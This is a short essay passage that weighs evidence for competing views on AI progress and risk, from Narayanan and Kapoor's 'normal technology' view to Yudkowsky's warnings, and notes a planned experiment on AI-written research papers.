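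Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting could fail soon, since the best bots had nearly caught up with a professional team by summer 2026. They would probably keep their broader view if it did. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that a new breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of that view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. That is consistent, but it means the best evidence will come from what organisations let AI decide. So far, for example, few federal judges use AI mainly for their decisions.

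Smith's fear is harder to test because the worst failures would be rare. Organisations could provide more evidence by reporting near misses, especially those in which separate offices made the same mistake.

Yudkowsky expects the danger to arrive at an unpredictable time, so another quiet year would be only weak evidence against him. Forecasts of AI progress don't help much with the timing either. He noted that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters still expected one around 2035. Progress in AI research is easier to observe. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with more papers and newer models, including Claude Fable 5. If the original authors start accepting the agents' papers, weak judgement will no longer be a good reason to expect AI research to stay in human hands.
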